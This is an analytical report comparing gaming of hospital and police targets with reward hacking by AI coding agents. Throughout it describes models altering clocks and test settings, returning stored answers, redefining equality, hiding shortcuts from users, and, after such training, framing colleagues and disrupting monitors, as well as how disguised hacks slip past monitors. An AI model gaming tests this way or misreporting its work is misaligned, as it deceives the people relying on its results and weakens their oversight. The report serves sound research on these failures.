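METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes the wording of its tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, as the experiments with impossible tests would suggest. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

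## What the two kinds of measured task have in common, and where they differ

Other models had interfered with METR's measurements before GPT-5.6 Sol did. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier METR evaluation in which models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in several ways, including replacing the function that returns the current time so that the scoring software got a false reading. Staff in English ambulance control rooms did almost the same when they changed response times from just over eight minutes to just under. Most other public-service cases resemble their coding counterparts less closely.

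### Matching the forms of gaming

| Form of gaming | In public services | In coding agents | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what counts | Counting a trolley as a bed, or filing a theft under a heading outside the daily report | Changing a test's expected answer to whatever the faulty code returns | Fair |
| Falsifying the result | Altering an ambulance response time | Altering the clock or the test settings so that a failure shows as a pass | Close |
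| Neglecting what nobody measures | Cancelling follow-up appointments at Bristol Eye Hospital | Leaving untested inputs or combinations of features broken | Close, but weak for special-casing |
| Keeping work out of the measurement | Holding patients in ambulances until the emergency department can see them in time | Changing the settings so that a test no longer covers the faulty code | Weak |
| Performing only for the known sample | Bringing in extra staff for the week of measurement | Storing the answers to the visible tests | Weak |

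Relabelling a theft doesn't alter the crime, just as changing a test's expected answer doesn't alter the program's output. But the police supervisor puts the theft in a different category without changing the definition of theft, whereas the agent changes the standard its output is judged by. The hallway trolleys are a closer match, because the hospital in effect stretched the meaning of "bed". The most similar coding case is GPT-5's object that counted as equal to any text, which changed what "equal" meant in a test that still required two things to be equal.

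Bristol Eye Hospital resembles an agent that gets each tested feature working but leaves combinations of those features broken. Both did the measured work. A function that returns stored answers does not do that work, so Bristol is a poor match for special-casing. The measured week in 2003 is also a poor match, because the patients who came in that week got real care from the extra staff.

A school provides a better example. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was found in 1989 to have given her students the answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Like the C compiler made of stored outputs, the students could then answer the tested questions whether or not they had learned anything.

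The match is weakest between patients whose waiting is not measured and code that is not tested. Bevan and Hood give another example of unmeasured waiting, which a voter raised with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. General practitioners had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so in many places patients could not book more than 48 hours ahead. Patients who had to ring again the next day were still waiting, but the target did not count that time. When a coding agent disables a test, it removes a check but does not create a queue.

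### Which features each form needs

Six features of a measured task seem likely to encourage gaming. No feature is fully present in every case.

| Feature | Emergency waits | Ambulances and waiting lists | Crime, England and Wales | Crime, Washington | Agents with ordinary tests | Agents with impossible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass threshold | Yes | Yes | In some forces | No | For each test | Yes |
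| Target known in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the direction | Yes | Yes |
| Work left unmeasured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the main problem |
| Categories open to interpretation | Yes | For some measures | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Record under the control of the party measured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Strong consequences for one number | Yes | Yes | In some forces | Yes | In training | No |

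Relabelling doesn't need a threshold, only a category that is open to interpretation and a label assigned by the party being measured. Commanders in Washington were under pressure to beat their earlier figures, so every theft that left the daily total helped. Hood and Piotrowska, who studied how British departments classify public spending, attribute this openness to the fact that people write spending categories in ordinary words rather than machine code. An official can therefore nearly always argue that an item belongs in a more convenient category. Hood and Piotrowska expect officials to over-report whatever looks good and under-report whatever looks bad, which fits both the hospital beds and the robberies.

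They also warn that new categories designed to limit gaming create new openings for it. For example, the 2026 definition of corridor care replaced the vague word "trolley" with five questions, each of which staff have to interpret. A unit test leaves much less room for interpretation because it is code. It still leaves some, since a programming language may let the programmer redefine a comparison, as GPT-5 did with "equal".

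Anyone who controls the record can falsify a result. The eight-minute ambulance target was unambiguous, but control-room staff still changed the recorded response times. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends asking of any measure who has access to the data and can change them. Falsification requires neither an ambiguous target nor a threshold, but a threshold determines which records are worth changing. If ministers had judged ambulance trusts on their average response time, staff could have gained by taking a few seconds off every recorded time, and inspectors would have found no spike at eight minutes.

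Neglect can occur only when some of the work is unmeasured and resources are limited. It can occur even when the record is accurate and the measured party doesn't control it, as was the case at Bristol, as far as anyone knows. A large part of health care was unmeasured. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care.

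A research agent described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) also did well on its measure at the expense of the real job. It was tuning a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups, and its score depended on how coherent the groups were. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by allowing finer groups, without falsifying or relabelling anything. The deeper levels collapsed into groups of one item each, which are perfectly coherent but useless for sorting.

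To delay the start of a patient's measured wait, a hospital needs to control the event that starts the clock, but it doesn't need to alter the record afterwards. Hospitals could leave patients queueing in ambulances because the four-hour wait began only at the hospital door. Starting it when the ambulance arrived in the car park would have prevented this, even if the same people had kept the figures.

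An agent can special-case tests only if it can see or guess them and they leave out some inputs. It doesn't need to control how the results are recorded. On the one-off tasks that Zhong and colleagues made from real software faults, OpenAI's models special-cased the tests most of the time, so locking the test files would have done little to stop them.

Different forms of gaming require knowing the test or target at different times. An agent has to know the test before it finishes the code, while a control room that alters its response times only has to know the target before it files the figures. If officials had announced the target at the end of the year, they would have prevented neglect and ambulance relocation but not the altered times.

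Impossible tests are a partial exception to the point about unmeasured work. Their main fault is that they measure the wrong thing, so even if they covered every possible input, the agent would still have to choose between following the specification and passing the tests.

None of the forms of gaming by coding agents requires strong consequences while the agent is working. In ImpossibleBench, an agent that failed was at most asked to try again, although earlier training may have rewarded it for passing tests. There is less evidence on whether gaming in organisations requires strong consequences. The comparison with Wales suggests that the star ratings affected ambulance performance, but it doesn't show how often staff in Wales altered their recorded times. Police also left much reported crime unrecorded before central targets existed, so inaccurate records can have causes other than gaming.

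### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain how rewarding an accurate measure can make the overall result worse. Their model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, which in economics means anyone who works on another's behalf. The agent divides effort between several tasks and bears a personal cost that rises with effort. The principal can't observe the effort directly and sees only a signal of the results, usually with some random error. Pay follows a simple rule:

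pay = fixed sum + rate × measured performance

Their main illustration is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which an exam measures, or on higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. A higher rate for exam results makes the teacher work harder on basic skills, but it may also draw time away from thinking. If the exam has no random error, the best rate is

best rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

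B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task becomes for the teacher as effort on the other increases. C₂₂ measures how much harder effort on thinking becomes as the teacher does more of it.

Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8 at the best level of effort. If C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 6. If the two tasks compete more strongly and the ratio is 1, the best rate falls to 2. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, the ratio is negative, and at −0.5 the best rate is 14.

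So the right reward for a perfectly measured task can be small, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can even be zero. A tamper-proof clock would have stopped ambulance response times from being altered, but it would not have settled how hard to push the eight-minute target. That depends on how much other patients lost out when ambulances reached category A calls faster. Where service improved for both groups, for instance because a trust bought more vehicles, a strong target was a good idea.

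They also prove a stronger result, using a builder who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder puts no effort into the unmeasured qualities. The builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task, and is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

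Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the builder to put every hour into speed, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for speed leads the builder to put no time into finishing promptly. With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's instructions. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even though the owner can measure timeliness.

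The model is a good reason to keep rewards weak where the unmeasured work is essential, but it doesn't show that English hospitals would have done better without targets. Its result relies on workers who put in enough effort without a bonus and divide it as the principal asks. Bevan and Hood describe long waits as a chronic feature of the health service for 40 years before the targets, so either goodwill and instructions weren't enough, or the service was short of money, or both.

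The fit with coding agents is looser. An agent earns no wage and has no aversion to effort, but it often has a limited number of steps, as in SpecBench, so work on one feature leaves fewer steps for others. The pass-rate reward used in training resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's pay rule, because each extra test passed adds the same amount to the reward. But under a hospital target or a binary reward, effort beyond the threshold earns nothing. That can be an advantage, because the builder's bonus draws all the effort into the measured task, while a threshold draws only the effort needed to reach it.

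Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies that don't depend on better measurement. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewarding the measured tasks can't draw effort from the others. An eye hospital could try this by reserving some doctors for follow-up appointments, if it had enough doctors. Another is to restrict what the agent may do instead of paying for good behaviour. Making test files read-only is one such restriction, and it works without anyone having to judge how the agent would have used the freedom to edit them.

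### An invented example with ten units of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that an agent may also manipulate the measure, which wastes some resources. The following example, invented for this report, compares that waste with what is lost by obeying a bad target.

A hospital has ten units of effort. It puts *a* units into measured work and *b* units into unmeasured work, and the value to patients is the square root of *a* × *b*, so neither kind of work has any value without the other. An even split gives the highest possible value, 5. A minister who sees only *a* sets a target of 8. The hospital can meet it honestly, or it can spend one unit on relabelling, which adds 3 to the reported figure.

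| What the hospital does | *a* | *b* | Reported figure | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its effort evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Meets the target honestly | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Relabels, and puts the effort it saves into unmeasured work | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Relabels, and leaves the effort it saves unused | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

Relabelling can therefore harm patients less than honest compliance with a bad target. In this example, it does so as long as it takes less than 1.8 units of effort.

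But the minister now has a false picture. If an inspector correctly reported that *b* was 4, the minister would calculate from this and the reported 8 a value of about 5.7, which is more than ten units of effort can produce. The target would look like a great success, and a natural next step would be to raise it to 9. Complying honestly with the new target would reduce the value to 3.

The result reverses easily. With a well-chosen target of 5, the hospital can produce the full value by complying honestly, but only 3.7 by relabelling to reach the same figure (*a* = 2, *b* = 7). The result also reverses if the hospital doesn't use the saved effort, as the last row of the table shows. If measured and unmeasured work were interchangeable, so that value was *a* + *b*, honest compliance would lose no value and relabelling would waste a unit of effort.

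The example also assumes that a label doesn't affect what happens to the case. That is roughly true of a trolley in a hallway, where the patient waits just as long whatever staff call it. But relabelling does direct harm, as well as falsifying the figure, when police cancel a rape allegation or when a control room moves an emergency call to a lower category, which gives the ambulance crew less reason to hurry.

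None of the inquiries into hospitals or police forces established what staff did with the effort they saved. The example is a reason not to assume that a relabelled figure always means worse service than an honest one, but it does little to excuse any particular hospital.

### Earlier comparisons between public targets and AI

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, compare the hallway trolleys, cancelled operations and queueing ambulances from Bevan and Hood with problems in recommendation systems and essay-marking software. They argue that AI makes Goodhart's law more important because training a model means optimising a measure. The measure is therefore a target from the start in machine learning, whereas a hospital measure becomes one later.

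That argument applies well to coding agents that learn from test results, but most of Thomas and Uminsky's AI examples involve humans gaming an algorithm. People buy fake reviews to rise in search results, and students may have memorised passages that score well with essay-marking software. In these examples the algorithm applies the measure, as the ministry does for hospitals. Thomas and Uminsky say that reward hacking is not their main interest. Their comparison therefore supports the claim that people game measures whoever or whatever applies them, but offers less support for a likeness between hospital managers and AI agents.

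They also misstate one of the hospital figures, writing that 90 per cent of patients were officially seen in under four hours. The 90 per cent was the level that 139 of 158 trusts had reached, not a national average, so it can't be compared directly with the 69 per cent in the patient survey.

The cases in both fields suggest that gaming is less certain than Thomas and Uminsky claim. They call it almost inevitable, especially when measures have too much power. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed their figures. The lower figure appears to come from spot checks at 41 trusts, where auditors found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't game the tests in any of the 120 attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment, although it did on a few of the harder puzzles in another study.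 Gaming is common enough to plan for, but a met target is more likely than not to involve no gaming that auditors could prove.

Thomas and Uminsky first recommend using several measures at once, because it is harder to game them all. England's star ratings already combined about 50 kinds of target, with a few key ones counting most, and gaming still occurred. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the researchers limited the number of levels in the hierarchy and added another measure, to stop the agent from raising coherence at the expense of a useful result. The agent then never met all three criteria together in 15 runs, and the researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted. The extra measures usefully exposed a trade-off that a single score had hidden, but they didn't produce a system that met the goal. The hospital cases give more support to Thomas and Uminsky's other suggestions,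 to collect qualitative accounts and involve the people affected, because patients and staff revealed much of what the figures left out.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, offer a classification instead of a list of parallels. They use "regulator" for whoever sets the measure, and distinguish four ways in which its link with the goal can fail:

- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus random error, and choosing the highest scores also chooses lucky errors. If the goal and the error vary equally and independently along a bell curve, a program that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better.
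- *Extremal*: the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. The research agent's groups of one item are an example.
- *Causal*: the regulator acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. The plainest version is a teacher who sets the marks and then changes them.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with different aims causes the failure. This includes what they call cobra effects, after the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

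The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can produce a gap between visible and held-out scores without any gaming. If a developer picks the best of a hundred programs by visible score, the winner will probably score lower on the held-out tests, even if every program was an honest attempt. This could explain some of the gap in SpecBench.

The altered ambulance times were a cobra effect that worked by manipulating the measure. Staff set the measure and changed nothing else, which resembles the causal variant, but Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that variant for the regulator's own actions. They treat a teacher working under someone else's rules as a different case, and the control-room staff were in that position. SpecBench's C compiler falls into two categories, since Codex wrote the table of stored answers and the outer program, acting for the developer, chose the table over a better compiler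 because it scored higher. Manheim and Garrabrant say the variants often occur together.

Their scheme is less helpful for telling the public-service cases apart. It counts both a relabelled theft and a falsified response time as manipulated measures, although the first depends on what a word means and the second on whether somebody changed a number. Bristol's neglected patients also fit the scheme poorly, because the measure of new patients' waits stayed accurate while other work that needed the same doctors suffered. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes that situation more directly.

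In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are not too rare.

Their distinction between weak and strong forms, applied loosely, separates two results that both count as gaming in SpecBench. In many of the experiments with graphics programs, the visible speed improved but the hidden speed did not, which resembles the weak form. With the C compiler, the visible score rose sharply as the held-out score fell to zero, which resembles the strong form. A table of stored answers can score almost perfectly while being worthless, which is a very large discrepancy. It is harder to think of a hospital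 that could do the same, since even one that falsified all its waiting times would still be treating patients.

### Differences in what is being measured

A developer who suspects that an agent has tampered with the tests can restore the originals and run them again. In their read-only experiments, Zhong and colleagues reverted any changed tests before scoring the program. Inspectors could not time a 2003 ambulance journey again, so they had to work from the surviving records. If someone started timing a call late or never wrote down a crime, those records may contain little evidence of it.

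Rerunning the same tests is a good check on falsified results but doesn't catch special-casing, because a program full of stored answers passes every time. Rerunning also helps the agent, which can try a shortcut, get the result at once and try another, whereas a hospital received its star rating once a year. In several of the SpecBench experiments, the worst gaps grew as the search went on, so quick feedback has drawbacks for the developer as well as advantages.

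Offence categories are open to dispute in a way that most test results are not. Two careful officers can disagree about whether shots that hit nobody were an assault with a dangerous weapon or the endangerment of others, and there may be no further fact that would settle it. Programmers who run the same test on the same code will nearly always get the same result. They may still disagree about whether the test is right, since the specification is usually in ordinary language, as OpenAI's engineers found when they reviewed benchmark problems. But the developer can settle that disagreement once for every program instead of case by case.

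Gaming hospital and police targets harms patients and crime victims directly. A man whose robbery is recorded as lost property may never hear from a detective, and a glaucoma patient can't get back the sight lost while an appointment was delayed. A special-cased function written in training harms nobody at the time. The same function could do serious damage in a hospital's prescribing software, but people would have a chance to test it before deciding to use it.

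When hospitals and police game their targets, the people harmed can independently report what happened. Surveys of patients and crime victims gave statisticians figures that hospitals and police couldn't edit. No one can report faulty code in this way until people use it, and by then later changes may have made the agent's work hard to find.

Ratchet effects appear only on the public-service side. Managers hold back because they expect a good result this year to raise next year's target, and Bevan and Hood cite research that found this effect in health service cost targets in the 1990s. A coding agent normally starts each task with no memory of the last, so it gains nothing later by holding back now. Developers do replace benchmarks that have become too easy, but an ordinary agent neither gains nor loses when they do. An agent that remembered earlier tasks and could work out that high scores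 led to harder ones might hold back for the same reason managers do.

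## Deliberate gaming by officials and learned gaming by trained models

The distinction between deliberate gaming by officials and learned gaming by models is only partly right. A manager who holds back performance this year to keep next year's target low has made a decision and could explain it. An agent that special-cases a test may not have decided anything in that sense, because training had made such code more likely before the agent saw the task. But a lot of gaming in hospitals and police forces is done out of routine, and many recent models work out in writing how to get past a test before they do it.

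### Bevan and Hood's four types

Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity. They sort service providers into four types by motive:

- *Saints* may not share all the government's goals, but they report their own failings. In 2000 St George's Healthcare twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme. It suspended the operations itself before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.
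- *Honest triers* broadly share the government's goals. They don't volunteer bad news, but they don't fiddle the figures either. In the 1990s Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery unit.
- *Reactive gamers* also broadly share the goals, but they game when they have a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood's example is the refusal to book GP appointments more than 48 hours ahead.
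- *Rational maniacs* don't share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Harold Shipman, a GP, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

The Bristol deaths show that care can be poor even when the figures are honest, and Shipman's murders had nothing to do with a target. Most of the hospital cases involve reactive gamers, officials who want patients to reach a ward quickly but still count a trolley as a bed to meet a target.

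A system of targets can survive a minority of gamers, but it is in more trouble if the targets turn honest organisations into gamers. Bevan and Hood think this happens, and call it a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the rule that bad money drives out good. Suppose two hospital trusts are equally short of beds. One reports its long waits and gets no stars, while the other relabels its trolleys as beds and gets two. The managers of the honest trust now know that they could have got two stars by relabelling, and so do the managers of every other trust that reads the published ratings.

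Bevan and Hood think the star ratings increased the share of organisations that gamed. Their evidence is thin, because nobody had counted the gamers before the ratings began and the studies they cite covered different targets. They admit they can't estimate how many organisations belonged to each type. The mechanism is still plausible, and they cite a similar account of the Soviet Union, where managers gave planners honest information only in exceptional "heroic periods".

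### Gaming without a fresh decision

Under Gresham's law, each organisation still chooses how to respond when it sees that honesty puts it at a disadvantage. Gaming can also continue after the people who chose it have left. *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated* (2008) argues that public-sector gaming is often organisational, and several of the cases above fit this.

Routine is the clearest way that officials come to game a target without devising the method themselves. Some of the staff who wrongly adjusted hospital waiting lists were juniors following an established procedure. In Washington, one captain helped to choose a label that kept thefts out of the daily report, and another later emailed officers asking them to use it. An officer who complied only had to follow an instruction. It isn't known whether the second captain copied the first, but British police officers had slang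 for such practices, which suggests that they learned them from one another.

Promotion can spread gaming even if officials don't copy each other. If a police force promotes the inspectors with the best figures, and some of those figures are false, more gamers will reach senior posts. James Patrick's evidence to Parliament described this incentive, although he did not trace particular careers. Supervisors may also have little reason to object. Bevan and Hood note that the bodies supervising Soviet factories were judged on the same indicators as the factories, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

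Selection by promotion resembles what happens to a model in training, where high-scoring behaviour becomes more common whatever produced the score.

### How reinforcement learning strengthens a special case

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game even if the model had no earlier intention to. A model's attempts at the same problem differ because it generates text partly at random. Each round of training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely and programs like the low-scoring ones less likely.

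Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem under the binary reward. Seven are honest but fail, and score 0. One returns stored answers, passes and scores 1. The average reward is 0.125. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for its group, so the attempt with stored answers scores 0.875 above average and each honest attempt scores 0.125 below. Training then favours stored answers and discourages honest attempts, including one that may have been a single line away from working.

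The speed of this process depends on how often honest attempts pass. In a simplified version, each round of training changes the ratio of special-cased to honest attempts as follows:

new ratio = old ratio × e^(average reward for special-casing − average reward for honest attempts)

If special-casing always passes and starts as 1 per cent of attempts, the rule gives these results:

| Honest attempts that pass | Special-casing after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
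|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 99% |
| 50% | 11% | 60% |
| 90% | 2% | 3% |

The example leaves out the improvement in honest attempts during training, which would slow special-casing down. But it does show why training with weak tests is most dangerous on problems that a model can't yet solve.

The training rule has no term for knowledge or intent. The model may produce its first special case by chance or by imitating legitimate lookup tables in human-written programs. But it has to produce a shortcut at least once before training can reinforce it.

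Reward can also teach a model behaviour that is close to what was intended but not the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests could learn to write good programs, to look for the expected answers, or to do some of each, and nobody could tell which from its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that with repeated training, a model that first exploited a weakness in one task may learn a general way of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards.

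### Models that plan a shortcut during a task

A deployed agent usually gets no reward for passing a test, and its training doesn't continue while it works, so whatever it does to pass comes from tendencies it already has and from its reasoning about the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples of that reasoning in OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR's software compared the program's result with a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the running software for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared almost infinitely fast, and a comment in o3's code described the trick.

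METR found gaming in only 0.7 per cent of runs by an earlier version of o3 on one large set of tasks, though it may have missed some cases. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a second set, RE-Bench, where o3 gamed every run of one task. The model could see the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to defeat and may have prompted the gaming.

METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knew of only one person who had gamed a task the way the models did. A few people occasionally used the simpler method of starting their clock late, much as an ambulance service could do when timing a call.

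This kind of planning is also partly learned. OpenAI found that, during training meant to improve their capabilities, o3 and newer models came to reason more about how a task was graded, rewarded or overseen, both in games and in tests of ability and behaviour. RL may therefore reinforce a habit of thinking about the grader, which a model can later use to find a trick that did not appear in training.

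### What a model's answers show about intent

After o3 produced one of its gaming plans, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it had gamed, it reliably answered that its actions fit what the user wanted.

The mixed answers make the "no" more informative, since a model that rejected every plan might only be reacting to a question that sounds like an accusation. o3 could evidently recognise at least some of its shortcuts as unwanted. But METR asked afterwards, so the question may have prompted a judgement that played no part in the original choice. METR also suggests that models may see such tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

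A model's writing during a task is better evidence of what it knew at the time. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek recognised the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning in 95 per cent of the attempts in which they gamed, but clearly told the user about it in only 27 per cent. What models say about shortcuts in general is a poor guide to what they do. Ozer and Nti also gave seven models 700 written dilemmas about work, and the models chose the shortcut only once. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, but gamed most of its coding attempts.

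*BAITBENCH* (2026) separates kinds of awareness more carefully. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and had a language model classify what the agents wrote in 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as gaming:

| What the agent's writing showed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 43% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 17% |
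| Some weaker awareness, such as a worry that results wouldn't generalise | 225 | 33% |
| No evident awareness, or no usable writing | 52 | 8% |

An agent in the first row knew how its trick worked but may have seen nothing wrong with it. Only the runs in the second row, about a sixth of the total, give clear evidence that the agent doubted whether the result counted.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that models gamed its tests deliberately, because they acknowledged a game's rules before breaking them, explicitly dismissed legitimate alternatives, and almost always reused a trick after using it once. Acknowledging the rules is good evidence that the models knew them. The repetition makes chance unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a model was following a plan or a habit, since a hospital clerk who has learned the wrong procedure will also repeat it.

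Written reasoning can also leave things out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, used answers revealed by its grading code without mentioning them in its reasoning. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead studied models' internal activity. From everyday stories that contained no gaming, they extracted a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model gamed. Weakening it moderately made a Qwen model cheat less, but weakening it further made the model read failing tests as passes. In one of OpenAI's open models, the pattern distinguished gaming from honest success but not from honest failure, so it may reflect difficulty with the task more than an intention to cheat.

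In ordinary speech, people game a target deliberately if they choose a method because it will meet the target, knowing that it defeats the purpose. The behaviour in some runs by o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description. This doesn't show that the models feel temptation or guilt, and Ozer and Nti don't claim that they do. Investigators also have to infer people's intent from behaviour, and in Washington people disagreed about whether the label changes were manipulation or correction.

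### Anthropic's experiment and the attempt to reproduce it

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether a model that learns to game coding tests also starts to behave badly elsewhere. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in unrelated situations.

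Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design and reproduce it with public models at the UK AI Security Institute. The model first learns that certain tricks exist, either from its instructions or from invented articles and blog posts. One trick is to use an object that counts as equal to anything, and another is to end the program with a success code before the tests can fail. The researchers then train the model with RL on coding problems where the tricks work, and finally test it in situations unrelated to passing coding tests.

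After Anthropic's models learned to game, they also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. Anthropic found that this wider misbehavior decreased when the training instructions told the model that gaming was allowed, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model that games with permission isn't learning to be an assistant that breaks rules.

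Golechha and colleagues got consistent gaming but much less consistent misbehaviour. In one version, they described the tricks to the models and explicitly asked them not to use them. RL overcame the request, and all four models learned to game under most settings. In the version with invented documents, OpenAI's two open models never learned to game, while both sizes of Olmo, a fully public model, did. The researchers' overall score is the average rate of misbehaviour on six tests:

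| Training run | Overall score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the test about a colleague, an AI trading assistant can invent a breach of the rules by a co-worker to expand its own role. The misbehaviour was serious but mostly confined to this scenario. A rate of 65 per cent on this test alone would produce an overall score of 10.8 per cent, which is most of the highest score.

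Some of the misbehaviour also had causes other than gaming. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised the score before any RL, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in a comparison run where the tricks didn't work. Golechha and colleagues couldn't copy Anthropic's training exactly because its details are private, so their results don't refute the original, but they do show that learning to game doesn't reliably make a model misbehave elsewhere.

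Permission also had a less clear effect in the replication. The researchers trained the smaller Olmo model under six instructions, ranging from forbidding the tricks to requesting them, and it learned to game under all six. On the tests about the colleague and the monitor, it misbehaved most when trained with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. This could easily be noise, because the researchers did only one run for each instruction.

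Other work suggests that models trained with permission to game do so mainly when the words granting permission are present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two small models with an extra sentence encouraging them to exploit a loophole. The models gamed almost every time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) are less reassured by results of this kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, they found that a model can behave well on standard questions and badly when a prompt resembles its training. After training on data that was 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. Inoculation prompts could also trigger misaligned answers, as could sentences of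 similar form with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

These experiments trained models on examples instead of through RL, so they don't directly test Anthropic's method. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its models, and that MacDiarmid's team also saw misbehaviour that appeared only in some contexts after safety training. A coding agent often works with prompts that resemble its training, so good behaviour in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave on those prompts.

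### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct by officials

The equivalent question about officials is whether people who fiddle a waiting list become readier to lie about other things. Surrey and Sussex Healthcare, the hospital trust with the hallway trolleys, appears in two of the cases above because it also suspended patients from its waiting list without a valid reason. But this is gaming of a second target rather than a different kind of misconduct, and the same pressure on the same managers could explain both cases.

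The inquiries described above examined figures and the pressure on staff, not how the people who changed the figures behaved afterwards. Testing whether gaming leads to other misconduct would need a comparison group, as the experiments on models have. Among hospitals under similar pressure, researchers could compare later findings of unrelated misconduct between staff at those where records were easy to alter and staff at those where they weren't. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether gaming had corrupted people or less honest people had been more willing to game.

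### Sanctions and training penalties

A sanction can deter people only if they expect it. English hospital managers could foresee the consequences of missing a key target because ministers had announced them. They had much less reason to expect punishment for gaming, since nobody systematically audited the figures. Ozer and Nti cite research on crime finding that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. By that standard, threatening dishonest managers with dismissal would have achieved little without more checking.

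A penalty in training doesn't depend on foresight. It makes the penalised behaviour less likely whether or not the model could have predicted it, but it affects only what the developer detects. Suppose a monitor inspects every program and changes the reward from 1 to −1 when it finds special-casing. It catches 80 per cent of the obvious special cases and 10 per cent of the disguised ones. If both kinds always pass the tests, their average rewards are:

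obvious: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

disguised: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

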